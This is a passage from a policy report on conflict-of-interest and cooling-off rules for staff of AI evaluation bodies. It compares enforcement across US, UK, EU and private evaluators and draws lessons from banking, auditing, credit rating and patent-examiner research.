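A's clause may help the evaluator by giving the tester time to loosen her ties to A, but A can decide whether to enforce it. A could release a loyal employee to become a tester at once and hold a critic to the full six months. An evaluator should ask candidates whether their former employer has waived any restriction and on what terms. It should also set its own recusal period, starting from the day the tester left A, regardless of whether A enforces the clause.

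A's confidentiality terms last longer, and they would still forbid her to tell her new colleagues about unpublished faults in its safeguards.

Some developers have also restricted criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms and released most former staff from them. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has argued that developers should not have such provisions. She pointed out that nondisclosure agreements usually already bind people with confidential information, so a ban on disparagement matters only when they use public information to criticise a developer.

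A promise not to disparage a former employer is a serious problem for a tester. METR's staff may publish what they can support from public sources, and METR's reports often criticise developers. A tester who had promised not to disparage developer A might be unable to sign a report that found A's safety argument weak. Even if she were willing to judge A fairly, she could have a legal reason to soften her wording. An evaluator should keep her off A's models for as long as the promise lasts, even if it long outlasts her loyalty to A.

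Barnes also described pressure that does not depend on any contract. A developer might be less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality policy on them more strictly, or make life harder for their colleagues. No recusal rule would protect an evaluator from this, because the developer can pressure the whole organisation.

### Standards and laws for evaluators

Evaluators have started to write common rules for themselves. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used its *AI Evaluator Forum* event page to announce a network of evaluation organisations and AEF-1, a new standard for independent evaluations. The standard, to which METR contributed, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access to a model and freedom to report its findings. Organisations adopt AEF-1 voluntarily, so it can bind a tester only if her employer makes it part of her job.

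The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to evaluators through the developers that hire them. Developers that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the public across the EU. A developer may be exempt if, for example, it has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Under the code, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, good information security and, where necessary, an agreement to protect commercial secrets. A tester could meet all three requirements even after leaving a developer only the week before.

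The European Commission's AI Office is working on more detailed requirements for outside evaluators under the code. Its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications these evaluators should have. The call describes these as requirements for organisations, but the office could still require each organisation to have a recusal policy for its staff. This would be a good moment to do so, because evaluators that want work under the code would have to comply. The workshop did not cover the scientific panel or the experts whom the Commission may appoint under Article 92, so it would not close the gaps in their cooling-off rules.

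Guidance from governments and developers has less force. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers, described how its member firms use outside assessments. One benefit it lists is "methodological independence", which means that someone else checks a claim using a different method. A former employee of A could provide this and still have a conflict of interest.

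Many proposals focus on who pays for evaluations. Tech Policy Press published a plan for frontier AI companies to pay into a shared fund for assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum making the first contribution. An evaluator paid from that fund would have less reason to please any one developer. But a tester who hoped to work for a particular developer would have the same reason as before to go easy on its models, because that developer would still decide whom to hire.

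American states have mostly regulated developers rather than evaluators. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models pay for an independent audit every year, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It does not require them to hire an outside evaluator, and it sets no cooling-off period for the people who do the assessments.

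California's September 2026 law on designating private verifiers gives the state a more direct way to influence evaluators. The state could designate only verifiers that recuse new staff from work involving their former employers and report any tester who leaves for a developer.

| Standard, law or proposal | Status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Evaluation organisations |
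| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code | Developers, and through them the evaluators they hire |
| AI Office's independence requirements | In development | Evaluation organisations |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Large developers |
| California's 2026 law on verifiers | Law | Private bodies that seek designation |
| 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing | Proposal | Organisations, and people who move between auditors and the companies they audit |
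| Charnock and colleagues | Proposal | Individual evaluators, including those who move to a competitor |

Only the last two proposals in the table clearly call for cooling-off periods for individuals. They are also the hardest to implement in California, where a private employer can't make departing staff wait before taking a new job. A legislature could change that by creating an exception for evaluators.

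Another approach is to penalise the organisation, as the one-year rule for company auditors does. If B hired the tester, METR would lose the right to assess B for a year. This would not restrict her contract, but B could remove its most critical assessor by hiring somebody from that assessor's team, and there are few other evaluators to take over. Requiring B to use a second evaluator as well would be safer.

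### The tester at METR and at Apollo

Suppose she joins Apollo in London on 1 March 2024, still owning shares in A. Apollo's published rule bars her from working on A's models. She sells the shares on 2 April, and from 3 April the rule no longer bars her. At CAISI, she would normally have had to wait until 31 December. Apollo may well have an internal rule that imposes a longer wait, but its published policy does not require one.

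Under its commitments, METR could recuse her or let her take part. If she was the only person who understood a particular kind of safeguard, METR might let her test A's model and have a colleague check her work. If METR thought the check had not resolved the conflict, it should tell readers that one of the testers worked at A until December 2023. Readers could then decide how much to trust the result, but they would not know about the friendships or resentments that made her old job matter.

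In December 2025, halfway through her work on B's model, she replies to B's recruiter and asks what the team does. At CAISI, she would have to stop the test at once unless an official authorised her to continue. At Apollo, her question would probably not give her a financial interest in B, so the published rule might not apply until she had an offer. METR would have to mitigate or disclose the conflict if it learned about the conversation, but its public summary does not specify when she must tell anyone.

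Both organisations could fix this by adding one sentence to their employment contracts, requiring staff to report any exchange with a developer about a job within, say, two working days. It could also take them off that developer's models until the talks ended. Because the rule would apply only during employment, it would be much safer legally than a waiting period, even in California.

She accepts B's offer in January and leaves on 28 February 2026. If she works for METR, she can join B the next day. If she works for Apollo and has the six-month clause, she may have to wait until late August. But if the job is at B's San Francisco office, she could ask a California court to declare the clause void. The two countries' courts might then disagree about whether she could start.

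No lobbying ban would apply to her at B, because those bans protect governments. On Monday 2 March she could join the Slack channel that B shares with METR and argue on B's behalf about the assessment she had half finished in December. If she had worked at CAISI instead, American law would bar her from doing this with CAISI for as long as the matter lasted. If B also had the right to approve METR's report before publication, it could ask her to review the draft, and she would then help decide what the public could read about tests she had run.

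METR can prevent this without limiting where she works. Its agreement with B could bar anyone who left METR in the past two years from handling METR's assessments on B's behalf or reviewing METR's drafts. B would only have to give that task to another employee. METR could also ask B to name everyone who reviewed a draft, to check whether any of them used to work at METR.

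## How the rules are enforced

Suppose the tester breaks her obligations twice in her first week at developer B, in March 2026. On Monday she emails her old team on B's behalf, arguing that the team's half-finished December assessment treated B's model unfairly. On Wednesday she tells B's engineers about a way to bypass developer A's safeguards that she found while testing A's unreleased model.

The email goes to people who know what she worked on and can keep a copy. Everyone who hears the conversation works for B, which gains from what she says and could get into trouble for using it.

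### From a CAISI colleague to the Justice Department

If she worked at CAISI, the email breaks section 207, the main federal statute on jobs after government, because she played a substantial part in the assessment. A former colleague who spots the problem can report it to an ethics official. According to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire*, each agency investigates suspected breaches by its own staff and must refer anything potentially criminal to the Justice Department. Prosecutors then decide whether to bring a case. The Office of Government Ethics checks how well agencies run their ethics programmes, mostly through periodic reviews.

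The penalties are in 18 U.S.C. 216, reprinted in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The tester could get up to a year in prison, a fine or both, and the maximum prison term rises to five years if she broke the law wilfully. The Attorney General can also sue her in civil court, where the government only has to show that she more likely than not broke the law. The civil penalty is up to $50,000 for each violation, or the amount B paid or offered her for the prohibited conduct, whichever is greater. Three emails about the assessment could cost her up to $150,000 if the court treated each as a separate violation. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order her to stop.

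B could lose money too. Once someone's conviction under the federal bribery and conflict-of-interest chapter is final, section 218 lets the government cancel a related contract, grant or ruling and recover what it spent. If her email had helped B win a contract, the government might recover its money from B. A civil penalty without a conviction would not allow this.

The same penalties apply to violations of section 208, which covers a tester who negotiates for a job with B while testing its model. But much of the law on recusal and job-seeking is in regulations that carry no criminal penalty of their own. If she had kept testing B's model after her first encouraging reply to its recruiter, but before any negotiation began, CAISI could have reprimanded, suspended, demoted or dismissed her, but prosecutors would have had no case under section 208 for that alone.

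CAISI loses those powers when she leaves. Agencies made 141 referrals to the Justice Department in 2025, and 28 of them involved people who left before their agency decided whether to discipline them. Section 207 applies to people who have already left, so if prosecutors turn down a case, the agency cannot discipline the person instead.

An agency can also make some conduct lawful in advance by waiving section 208 for a particular employee. Dylus-Yukins and Payne (2026) report in *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs* that agencies issued 249 of these waivers in 2025, about twice the annual average of 120 for the previous four years. They work for the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter ethics enforcement, and they take the increase as a sign that officials excuse conflicts more readily. They may be right, but a count of waivers can't show how many were justified.

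### How many section 207 cases reach prosecutors

Prosecutions under section 207 are rare. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Conflict of Interest Prosecution Surveys Index (by Statute)* lists 11 cases in the surveys for 2015 to 2024, including five since the 2020 survey and none in the 2024 survey. Section 208 appears in 48 cases in the same surveys. The two-year bar on managers last appears in the 2011 survey.

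Only two of the 141 referrals in 2025 involved section 207, and the statistics don't show why. Most former officials may obey the law, which is plausible, since employees often ask ethics officials about jobs after government. Or agencies may rarely hear about breaches by people who no longer work for them.

The Justice Department accepted eight of the referrals made in 2025, declined 121 and had not decided on 12 by the end of the year. Dylus-Yukins and Payne see waning interest in prosecuting ethics violations, but their figures suggest a more mixed picture. The Treasury alone made 81 of the referrals, and prosecutors declined 75 of those. They declined 46 of the 60 referrals from everyone else, or 77%, and some of the remaining 14 were still undecided. Agencies must refer any potential crime, so some of these cases were presumably weak, and prosecutors should decline weak cases.

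Discipline of current staff is more common, but seldom for breaking the rules most relevant here. Agencies took 1,098 disciplinary actions in 2025 for violations of the standards of conduct. Fifty-eight involved the impartiality rules, which include recusal from a former employer's matters, and three involved the rules on seeking other employment. In the same year, senior officials filed 3,568 notices that they had begun negotiating for jobs outside government. Three disciplinary actions seems very low by comparison, although people who file a notice are probably the most careful to recuse themselves.

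Agencies also have fewer people to look for breaches. Dylus-Yukins and Payne count 274 fewer full-time ethics officials across the executive branch than a year earlier. The White House had 18 ethics officials in 2024 and four in 2025, which could matter to CAISI if three of its senior officials move there as planned. About three quarters of agencies' lead ethics officials spent less than a quarter of their time on ethics.

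Outside groups sometimes notice what an agency has missed. Campaign Legal Center's *Demanding Ethics Enforcement in the Trump Administration* lists complaints against Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, for allegedly failing to recuse herself from her former employers' matters, and against a Homeland Security official over contracting decisions that may have involved a former employer. Reporters and campaigners watch a cabinet secretary closely and can check her conduct against her ethics agreement. CAISI may have no written record of a tester's recusal, in which case an outsider would not know if the tester had broken it.

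### Why help behind the scenes is hard to detect

Suppose that instead of sending an email, the tester drafts B's complaint about the December assessment for a colleague to sign. Section 207 allows this unless she intends CAISI to know that she wrote it, and the document may be identical either way. Officials at CAISI might recognise her favourite argument, or a detail that only someone on the team would know, but they could not tell from that whether she meant them to recognise it.

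The evidence would be in B's drafts and messages, which CAISI has no routine power to read. B has no duty to report who wrote the complaint. Prosecutors could demand the documents, but they would need a reason to investigate, and lawful help is not a reason.

The Wednesday conversation is even harder to discover. CAISI's access logs might show if she had downloaded test results before leaving, but not what she remembered. B's next model might resist the attack that defeated A's safeguards, and A might never learn of it, because developers don't show competitors how their safeguards work. Even if A found out, B could say that its own engineers had thought of the same defence. That might well be true, since teams attacking similar models often find similar faults.

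Someone inside B would probably have to come forward. An engineer might object at the time, or describe the meeting after moving to A. B's lawyers also have a reason to ask what a new recruit is sharing, because A could sue B for using A's trade secrets.

Prosecutors can prove that a former official gave private help when they have a reason to investigate. Richard Olson, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, pleaded guilty to charges that included helping Qatar influence US policy within a year of leaving government. A judge sentenced him in 2023 to three years' probation and a fine of about $93,000. His offence fell under the special rule on foreign governments, so the same private advice to an American company would generally have been legal.

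CAISI could ask developers to name everyone who worked on a formal response to its findings, which would make hidden help from former testers easier to detect. Disclosure would not make such help unlawful, but officials could consider a former tester's inside knowledge when they read the response.

### British breach letters

If the tester worked at AISI and her department approved the job with a one-year lobbying ban that covered the email, her former colleagues could report the email to the department, which would have to decide whether she had broken her conditions. The department could have disciplined her while it employed her, but she has left, and no statute makes breaking the Business Appointment Rules an offence or sets a fine for it.

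The department could try to enforce the ban as a term of her old employment contract, and an English court would judge it as it would a clause in an Apollo contract. The Wednesday conversation could lead to a claim for breach of confidence. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some disclosures by former officials a crime, but it covers subjects such as defence and intelligence, and would cover a fault in a commercial model's safeguards only in some circumstances.

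When the most senior leavers break the rules, the usual response is a public letter. Stuart (2026), in *Correspondence*, wrote one on 18 June as head of the Civil Service Commission to Samantha Harrison, a former interim permanent secretary at 10 Downing Street who later advised the health department. ACOBA, the committee that then handled such cases, had approved Harrison's independent consultancy in August 2023 on condition that she sought advice on each new client before starting work.

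The Commission examined her work for four clients:

- She did five days' work for Carnall Farrar with only provisional advice, which ACOBA had sent her in February 2024.
- She worked for Newmarket in September 2023 and applied in October. Her old department's application did not reach ACOBA until January 2024.
- She worked for Huma on several days between August and December 2023 without applying.
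- She served on System C's advisory board in the second half of 2023 without applying.

Stuart recorded all four as a single breach. Harrison said that she had overlooked the requirement while she had several applications in progress. She had also followed the conditions in her provisional advice, and the Commission found no evidence to the contrary. The Commission published the letter on its website and sent a copy to the Cabinet Office's director of propriety and ethics. It imposed no fine or other penalty.

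Harrison had reported several of the four herself, in a letter dated 12 June 2026. The Commission had recently learned of the Carnall Farrar work, but Stuart did not explain how. All of the work had taken place more than two years earlier. A system that depends this much on people reporting themselves will mostly catch those who are careful or honest, and the tester would have good reason to keep quiet about the Wednesday conversation.

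Sometimes the new employer reveals the breach. *Letter from ACOBA to the Cabinet Office regarding a breach* (Doverty, 2025) says that Installio, a company that provides heat pump installers, announced on LinkedIn that the former energy minister Lord Callanan had become a director before he had ACOBA's advice. The appointment also appeared on a trade news site and in his register of interests. He did not answer ACOBA's request for an explanation. Doverty told ministers that the government owned "both the Rules and their enforcement", so it had to decide what to do next. B could likewise reveal an unapproved move by announcing its new head of safeguards, but the announcement would not show what she told its engineers.

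A public letter could seriously harm a consultant who relies on Whitehall contacts, but it would matter less to an engineer whose employer values her for knowing how to attack a model. The Commission's power to assess breaches covers directors general and permanent secretaries, so a tester would normally answer to her department instead.

### The Civil Service Commission's audits and review

Departments have long made these decisions with little supervision. In 2017 the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government's management of the Business Appointment Rules* found that the Cabinet Office, which owned the Rules, did not oversee whether departments complied with them. Ministers have since asked the Civil Service Commission to audit departments regularly. The Commission's *The Audit Process* (2026) says the audits examine how departments handle applications at lower grades and are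 also a way to share good practice between departments.

Markson (2026) reported in *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules* that the audit programme would extend to 20 ministerial departments and use application data from 2025–26 to find inconsistencies. The Civil Service Commission published the first audit on 17 September 2026. The audit programme is the more useful of the Commission's two projects for AI testers, because a department decides their cases. An audit could show, for instance, that one department imposes a lobbying ban on engineers and another does not. Application data will not identify testers who never applied, or who agreed to their conditions and then ignored them.

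The Commission published its wider review on 17 November. It covers senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers, and recommends ways to modernise how the government manages their departures. Ministers will decide which recommendations to adopt, so the review did not itself create a penalty for breaking the Rules.

The Ethics and Integrity Commission also wanted a wider lobbying register in its July report, according to Civil Service World. A register that named the people who lobbied AISI for B would help officials and journalists detect a former tester lobbying during her ban. To be much use, it would have to cover a company's own employees, because B is more likely to send its staff than an outside lobbying firm.

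### Discipline and pensions in the EU

The European Commission keeps some disciplinary power over people who have left. Article 86 of the EU Staff Regulations makes both serving and former officials liable to disciplinary action for breaching their duties, whether deliberately or through negligence. Equivalent provisions cover temporary and contract staff, so a former AI Office specialist remains liable after her contract ends.

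If her conditions prohibited contact with the office, her old colleagues could report the email. Normally, the Commission's disciplinary office would investigate, or OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, would do so if the case were serious. The appointing authority would then decide. It can issue a written warning or a reprimand by itself, but it must consult a disciplinary board before imposing a heavier penalty.

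Most of the heavier penalties, such as demotion or dismissal, can't affect someone who has already resigned. If a former official receives a retirement pension, the authority can withhold part of it for a fixed period. It must leave her a minimum income, and the deduction can't reduce what her dependants receive.

Withholding an EU pension could be a serious penalty for a retired director who lobbies the Commission, but it would not affect a tester in her thirties who left after two years without one. The Commission could reprimand her, which might matter to her if she hoped to return to an EU institution, but a reprimand would not affect her salary at B.

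The European Ombudsman can investigate whether the Commission handled a case properly, but cannot punish the former official or overturn the decision. In May 2021 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission dealt with staff moving to outside jobs, including people on unpaid leave, and examined 100 files. The Commission had refused only two of the requests in those files.

Many of the moves may have posed little risk, so two refusals in 100 do not prove that the Commission was lax. The Ombudsman's more telling criticism, when she closed the inquiry in May 2022, was that the Commission approved jobs on conditions it could not easily monitor. She wanted it to forbid a job temporarily if no enforceable condition would deal with the risk. She also suggested that it approve jobs only if the new employer published the restrictions on its website.

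Requiring employers to publish the restrictions on their new hires would be an easy improvement for the AI Office. If B had to post that its new engineer could not work on the safeguards she had tested, her colleagues would know when to object. A would also learn that someone who had tested its models now worked for a competitor.

The Ombudsman was more favourable in the competition manager's case, finding no maladministration, but did not test how the Commission would discover a breach that nobody reported.

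### What an independent evaluator can do

METR or Apollo can dismiss a tester who hides a job offer or assesses a company in which she owns shares. After she leaves, either organisation would have to rely on her contract. The organisation could sue her for any loss she caused by breaking a valid term, and ask a court to stop her from disclosing more confidential information. But the email to her old team might not break any term unless she or B had agreed that she would not handle the assessment.

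The Wednesday conversation would probably breach her duty of confidentiality. If Developer A found out and could prove what happened, it could sue her or B for misusing its trade secrets. A might also have a claim against the evaluator, her former employer, depending on what the evaluator had promised about its staff. The evaluator would often struggle to show a financial loss of its own, since the secret belonged to A.

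A can act more quickly by ending the evaluator's access. This would punish the whole organisation for one person's breach, and the public would lose an outside check on A's models. The threat gives evaluators good reason to supervise their staff closely, but also a reason to keep quiet about breaches, because an evaluator that admits to a leak may lose access to several developers at once.

Disclosure can repair some of the damage if the breach affected a report. Suppose METR learned that the tester had been discussing a job with B while she judged its safeguards. METR could ask someone else to repeat the doubtful parts of the assessment, then publish a correction explaining why. Its promise to disclose conflicts it has not mitigated suggests it would do so, but no regulator would enforce that promise. Readers would have to trust METR to publish a correction that damaged its own reputation.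 If it did, they would have more reason to trust its other reports.

An evaluator paid by a government may face much heavier penalties than one doing identical work for someone else. For example, the AI Office could require METR, as a condition of its contract, to report staff conflicts promptly, and keep the right to end the contract if METR concealed one.

### The four systems compared

The table follows the tester after she has left for B. It assumes that the email broke a restriction in each system.

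| Former employer | Who could notice | Who investigates | Who decides | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Former colleagues, for the email; someone at B, for the conversation | The agency, then the Justice Department | Prosecutors, then a court | Up to five years in prison for a wilful breach of section 207; civil penalties |
| AISI | The same people | Her former department | The department | No statutory penalty for breaking the Rules |
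| AI Office | The same people | The Commission's disciplinary office or OLAF | The appointing authority | A warning or reprimand; a temporary pension deduction if she receives one |
| METR or Apollo | The same people, or a developer whose secrets leaked | The evaluator | The evaluator, or a court if it sues | Damages or a court order |

The American penalty is by far the heaviest, but it applies only to the email. Trade secret law would have to cover the conversation. The British and EU rules restrict both, but their penalties for someone in her position are much weaker.

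No enforcement action against current or former AI testing staff appears to be on public record in any of the four systems, but there has been little time for one. The American institute began work only in 2024, so just one of the ten prosecution surveys covers a period when its staff could have left for a developer. The surveys also appear late, and the U.S. Office of Government Ethics published the 2024 survey in July 2025.

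Most lesser penalties would never become public. American agencies report disciplinary actions as totals without names, a British department could write privately to a grade 6 tester about her conduct, and an evaluator could dismiss someone without announcing the reason. A developer that suspected a leak might also prefer to settle quietly rather than describe the weakness in its safeguards in court.

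## What stricter rules in banking and auditing suggest for AI testers

None of the rules for AI testing staff automatically stops the hypothetical tester from starting at developer B the day after she leaves. Congress has been stricter with some other people who judge private companies. It makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the firm's former employee now runs that company's finances. And it requires credit rating agencies to recheck the work of analysts who leave for a company they rated.

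### The one-year ban on senior bank examiners

For one year after leaving her agency, a senior examiner may not accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from a bank she examined, under 12 U.S.C. 1820(k). Congress passed the ban in 2004, and it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, under *One-year post-employment restrictions*.

*One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (Federal Register, 2005) defines a "senior examiner" as someone with continuing, broad and lead responsibility for a particular bank, whose work on that bank takes up a substantial part of her time and brings her into routine contact with its staff. The restrictions apply only if she held that role for at least two of her last 12 months in the job. Someone who leads a single targeted review, makes short periodic visits or divides her time among many banks is exempt,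 because bank regulators thought she was unlikely to form the close relationship that worried Congress.

A law for AI testers that copied this definition would miss most of them. A model test may take a few weeks, and one tester often works on several developers' models in a year. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic lasted three weeks, so under such a law the person who did it could have joined Anthropic the next day. It would be better to base the ban on the judgements testers make. It could cover anyone who, in her last year, helped decide whether a developer's safeguards had worked or what the report on them would say.

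The ban extends to any company that controls the bank, but not to that company's other subsidiaries. Under a similar rule, a tester of Google DeepMind's models could not join Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, but could join Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car business. A former examiner may also join a consulting firm that works for the bank if she stays out of that work. The head of her agency can waive the ban if doing so would not affect the integrity of the agency's supervision.

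If she breaks the ban, the agency must seek a fine of up to $250,000, an order removing her from the job and excluding her from the banking industry for up to five years, or both. The fine alone would not deter many AI researchers, since someone earning $2 million a year would make it back in under seven weeks. Exclusion from the industry is a much greater threat, but no agency has that power over people who work for AI developers.

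The ban also does little to protect competitors' secrets, because the tester could still immediately join a third developer whose models she had never tested.

Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners* (2020) provides some evidence of how the ban works in practice. The inspector general's office visited four of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. In 2017 and 2018, no senior examiner left any of the four for a bank covered by the ban. At three of them, less senior examiners did leave for institutions they had supervised. Senior examiners told the office that the penalties discouraged them from seeking such jobs.

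This is consistent with the ban working, but the numbers are small, and senior examiners may have had other reasons to stay. The inspectors did not look at how the Reserve Banks checked where people worked after leaving, but found that the Reserve Banks disagreed about who was covered. One cautiously designated every member of a team dedicated to a single institution, while another designated only examiners who supervised a single firm. An AI testing body would face the same problem if a law referred to "senior testers" without defining them.

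### The auditor rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (U.S. Code § 78j–1) penalises the firm that an employee left, rather than the employee, who breaks no law by moving. An accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit began.

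If an auditor finishes work on a company's accounts on 1 March 2026 and becomes the company's chief financial officer in April, her old firm can't begin another audit of the company until March 2027. This applies however junior she was, because the statute covers people who took part in the audit "in any capacity". *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* describes the Securities and Exchange Commission's own rule, which covers any job overseeing financial reporting and applies beyond the legal entity that issues the shares.

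The rule covers only jobs in which the former auditor would be responsible for the figures her old colleagues check. She knows which records they sample and which explanations they accept, so she would know where to hide a problem. The equivalent job at B would be writing its safety reports or preparing its answers to evaluators. The rule would not cover an engineer who joined B to make its models faster.

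A listed company must have its accounts audited, so if a hire disqualifies its auditor, it has to find another firm. That gives it a reason to be careful about whom it hires. Most AI developers can decline an outside evaluation, and they might welcome losing a critical evaluator for a year. The auditor rule would therefore make sense for AI only where a law required developers to have their models tested.

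Another part of the same statute could apply sooner. The partner who leads an audit, and the one who reviews it, must hand over to someone else after five consecutive years with the same client. The Federal Reserve similarly limits how long an examiner can lead the supervision of a large bank. A five-year limit would have no effect on AI testers who stay for two years, but a testing body could change the lead tester for each developer after every second model. The tester would then have less time to become friendly with B's staff, and her successor might notice anything she had let pass.

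### Rechecking the work of people who leave

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the companies they rate sometimes hire their analysts. When an analyst who worked on a company's rating goes to work for that company, the U.S. Code's *§ 78o–7* requires the agency to conduct a look-back review. The agency must examine any action it took on the rating within a year after the analyst worked on it, decide whether her conflict of interest influenced the rating, and revise the rating if appropriate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.17g–8* (2020) requires agencies to have procedures for cases where a review finds such influence.

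The statute also makes these moves public. An agency must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission when someone who left it within the past five years joins a company it rated in the 12 months before they started there, and the commission must publish the report. The requirement covers senior officers, people who worked on the company's ratings and their supervisors. Under a similar rule for AI, developer A would learn that one of its testers had gone to a competitor. Neither the British nor the EU rules require anyone to tell it.

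Federal Reserve examiners of any seniority face a similar review. When an examiner joins an institution she examined in the past 12 months, her Reserve Bank must review her working papers, normally within 60 days of her departure. None of the 2017 and 2018 reviews that the inspector general read found a compromised examination.

That result is mildly reassuring. But at one of the four Reserve Banks, the examiner's former manager did the review, and a manager who approved the work the first time has some reason to approve it again. Working papers also can't show questions the examiner chose not to ask.

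### Favours to future employers

These rules are based on the assumption that people go easy on companies they hope to join. The best evidence comes from the US patent office, whose examiners often leave to join the law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

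The office granted 63% of all applications. Examiners who later joined a law firm were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to approve that firm's applications than those from other firms. The lower figure means about one extra patent for every 12 applications.

The lower estimate accounts for two innocent explanations: the examiner may be generous to everyone, or the hiring firm may file unusually good applications. It does so by comparing how the same examiner treated different firms and how the same firm fared with different examiners. Applications also reach examiners more or less at random within each technical field, so examiners could not simply pick the easy ones. Later patents cited the favoured patents 21–27% less often, which suggests that examiners had approved weaker inventions.

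Examiners' leniency extended to firms that did not hire them. People often know where they want to live before they know who will employ them, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other law firms in the same ZIP code as an examiner's eventual employer. Examiners were about 5 percentage points more likely to approve those firms' applications. They also favoured firms near the universities they had attended, and they had chosen those universities before they saw any applications. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

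This is worrying for AI testing because there are so few frontier developers that a tester may see almost every company she assesses as a possible employer. The temptation may also be greater, since the gap between AISI's pay and developers' offers is far wider than the gap between patent examiners' and patent lawyers' pay. After two years, a patent examiner earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent lawyer could earn up to $160,000.

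But patent examiners work with unusually little supervision. A senior examiner must approve a junior's decisions, but seniors are busy with their own cases and are rewarded for their unit's output, so approval is mostly a formality. Several people usually work on a model evaluation. If they have time to check each other's judgements, a single tester should find it harder to favour a company.

Studies of credit rating analysts found a smaller effect. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies at the same time. The analysts rated their future employers more generously, by about 10% of a standard deviation, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary. The other agencies' ratings provide an outside benchmark, but the comparison would miss any leniency those agencies shared. Kempf (2015) found a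 bias of about the same size in another group of analysts, even though those who moved were more accurate overall.

Rating analysts also work for private firms whose customers can lose money on a bad rating. Government testers have no such customers, so the results may not carry over to them.

### When being tough gets people hired

A company might also want to hire the person who gave it the most trouble. According to what economists call the schooling hypothesis, officials work harder and regulate more strictly to show outside employers what they can do.

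deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The law firms that defend companies against the commission tended to hire its tougher lawyers. There were also some signs of leniency among lawyers who probably worked in Washington. The study measured how tough lawyers were in general, so it could have missed a lawyer who was strict with most defendants and gentle with the clients of one firm.

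Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used a large set of public CVs to track people moving between banks and their regulators. More regulators left for the private sector in periods of intense enforcement. This is easier to explain by strict enforcement increasing demand for people who understand the rules than by banks rewarding leniency. But the study compared states and periods rather than individual decisions, so a few examiners could have done large favours for future employers without changing the totals.

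More recent work on senior federal regulators supports the same conclusion. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that those who had moved between government and industry enforced more strictly than their peers and handled more complex rules. Industry experience may have made them better at the job, or agencies may have given them the harder work. In either case, some of them could still have favoured a particular company.

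Both motives could affect the same AI tester. If she wants a job at B, she has reason to impress its engineers by breaking its safeguards in a way nobody else has thought of, and to please its managers by describing the fault mildly in the public report. She would look tougher than her colleagues even though the report understated what she found. Anyone checking for bias should therefore compare the report's final wording with the test records, as well as asking whether she found enough faults.

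CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes from conflicting studies like these that the effects of such moves depend on the agency and the job. Model testing resembles litigation, because outsiders can recognise skill, but also patent examination, because much depends on private judgements about when to stop looking.

### What officials did when Congress restricted contact

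All these studies observe what people did before they moved, but they don't show what would happen if a law made moving harder. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examines this with payroll data on 22 million federal employees. It studies the one-year ban on contacting a former agency in section 207, the main US law on jobs after government. The ban applies only to people whose basic pay reaches a threshold.

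In 33 agencies, an unusual number of salaries were just below the threshold. The researchers estimate that 49% of staff in these agencies responded to it, giving up an average of $6,400 a year to avoid the ban. People near the threshold also accepted fewer promotions.

Other rules can also make salaries cluster below the threshold. In 2026, for instance, a general cap on federal pay is only $20 below it. The best evidence that the ban itself has this effect comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission, where salaries clustered below the threshold only after staff lost their exemption from the ban in 2013.

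The end of the exemption also provided a rare test of whether a cooling-off law changes how officials work. After it ended, lawyers earning more than the threshold increased their enforcement actions relative to lower-paid colleagues. That suggests they had been holding back while they could leave without restrictions.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then used a mathematical model to estimate what other rules would do. Extending the contact ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. These effects are tiny, partly because people can avoid the ban by accepting slightly lower pay. They are also of little use for predicting the effects of a ban on taking the job at all, which would be a much greater burden on a tester than a ban on contacting her old office.

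Congressional staff behaved similarly. A 2007 law barred those earning at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers for a year after they left. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* examined pay records for all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that staff kept their pay below that level.

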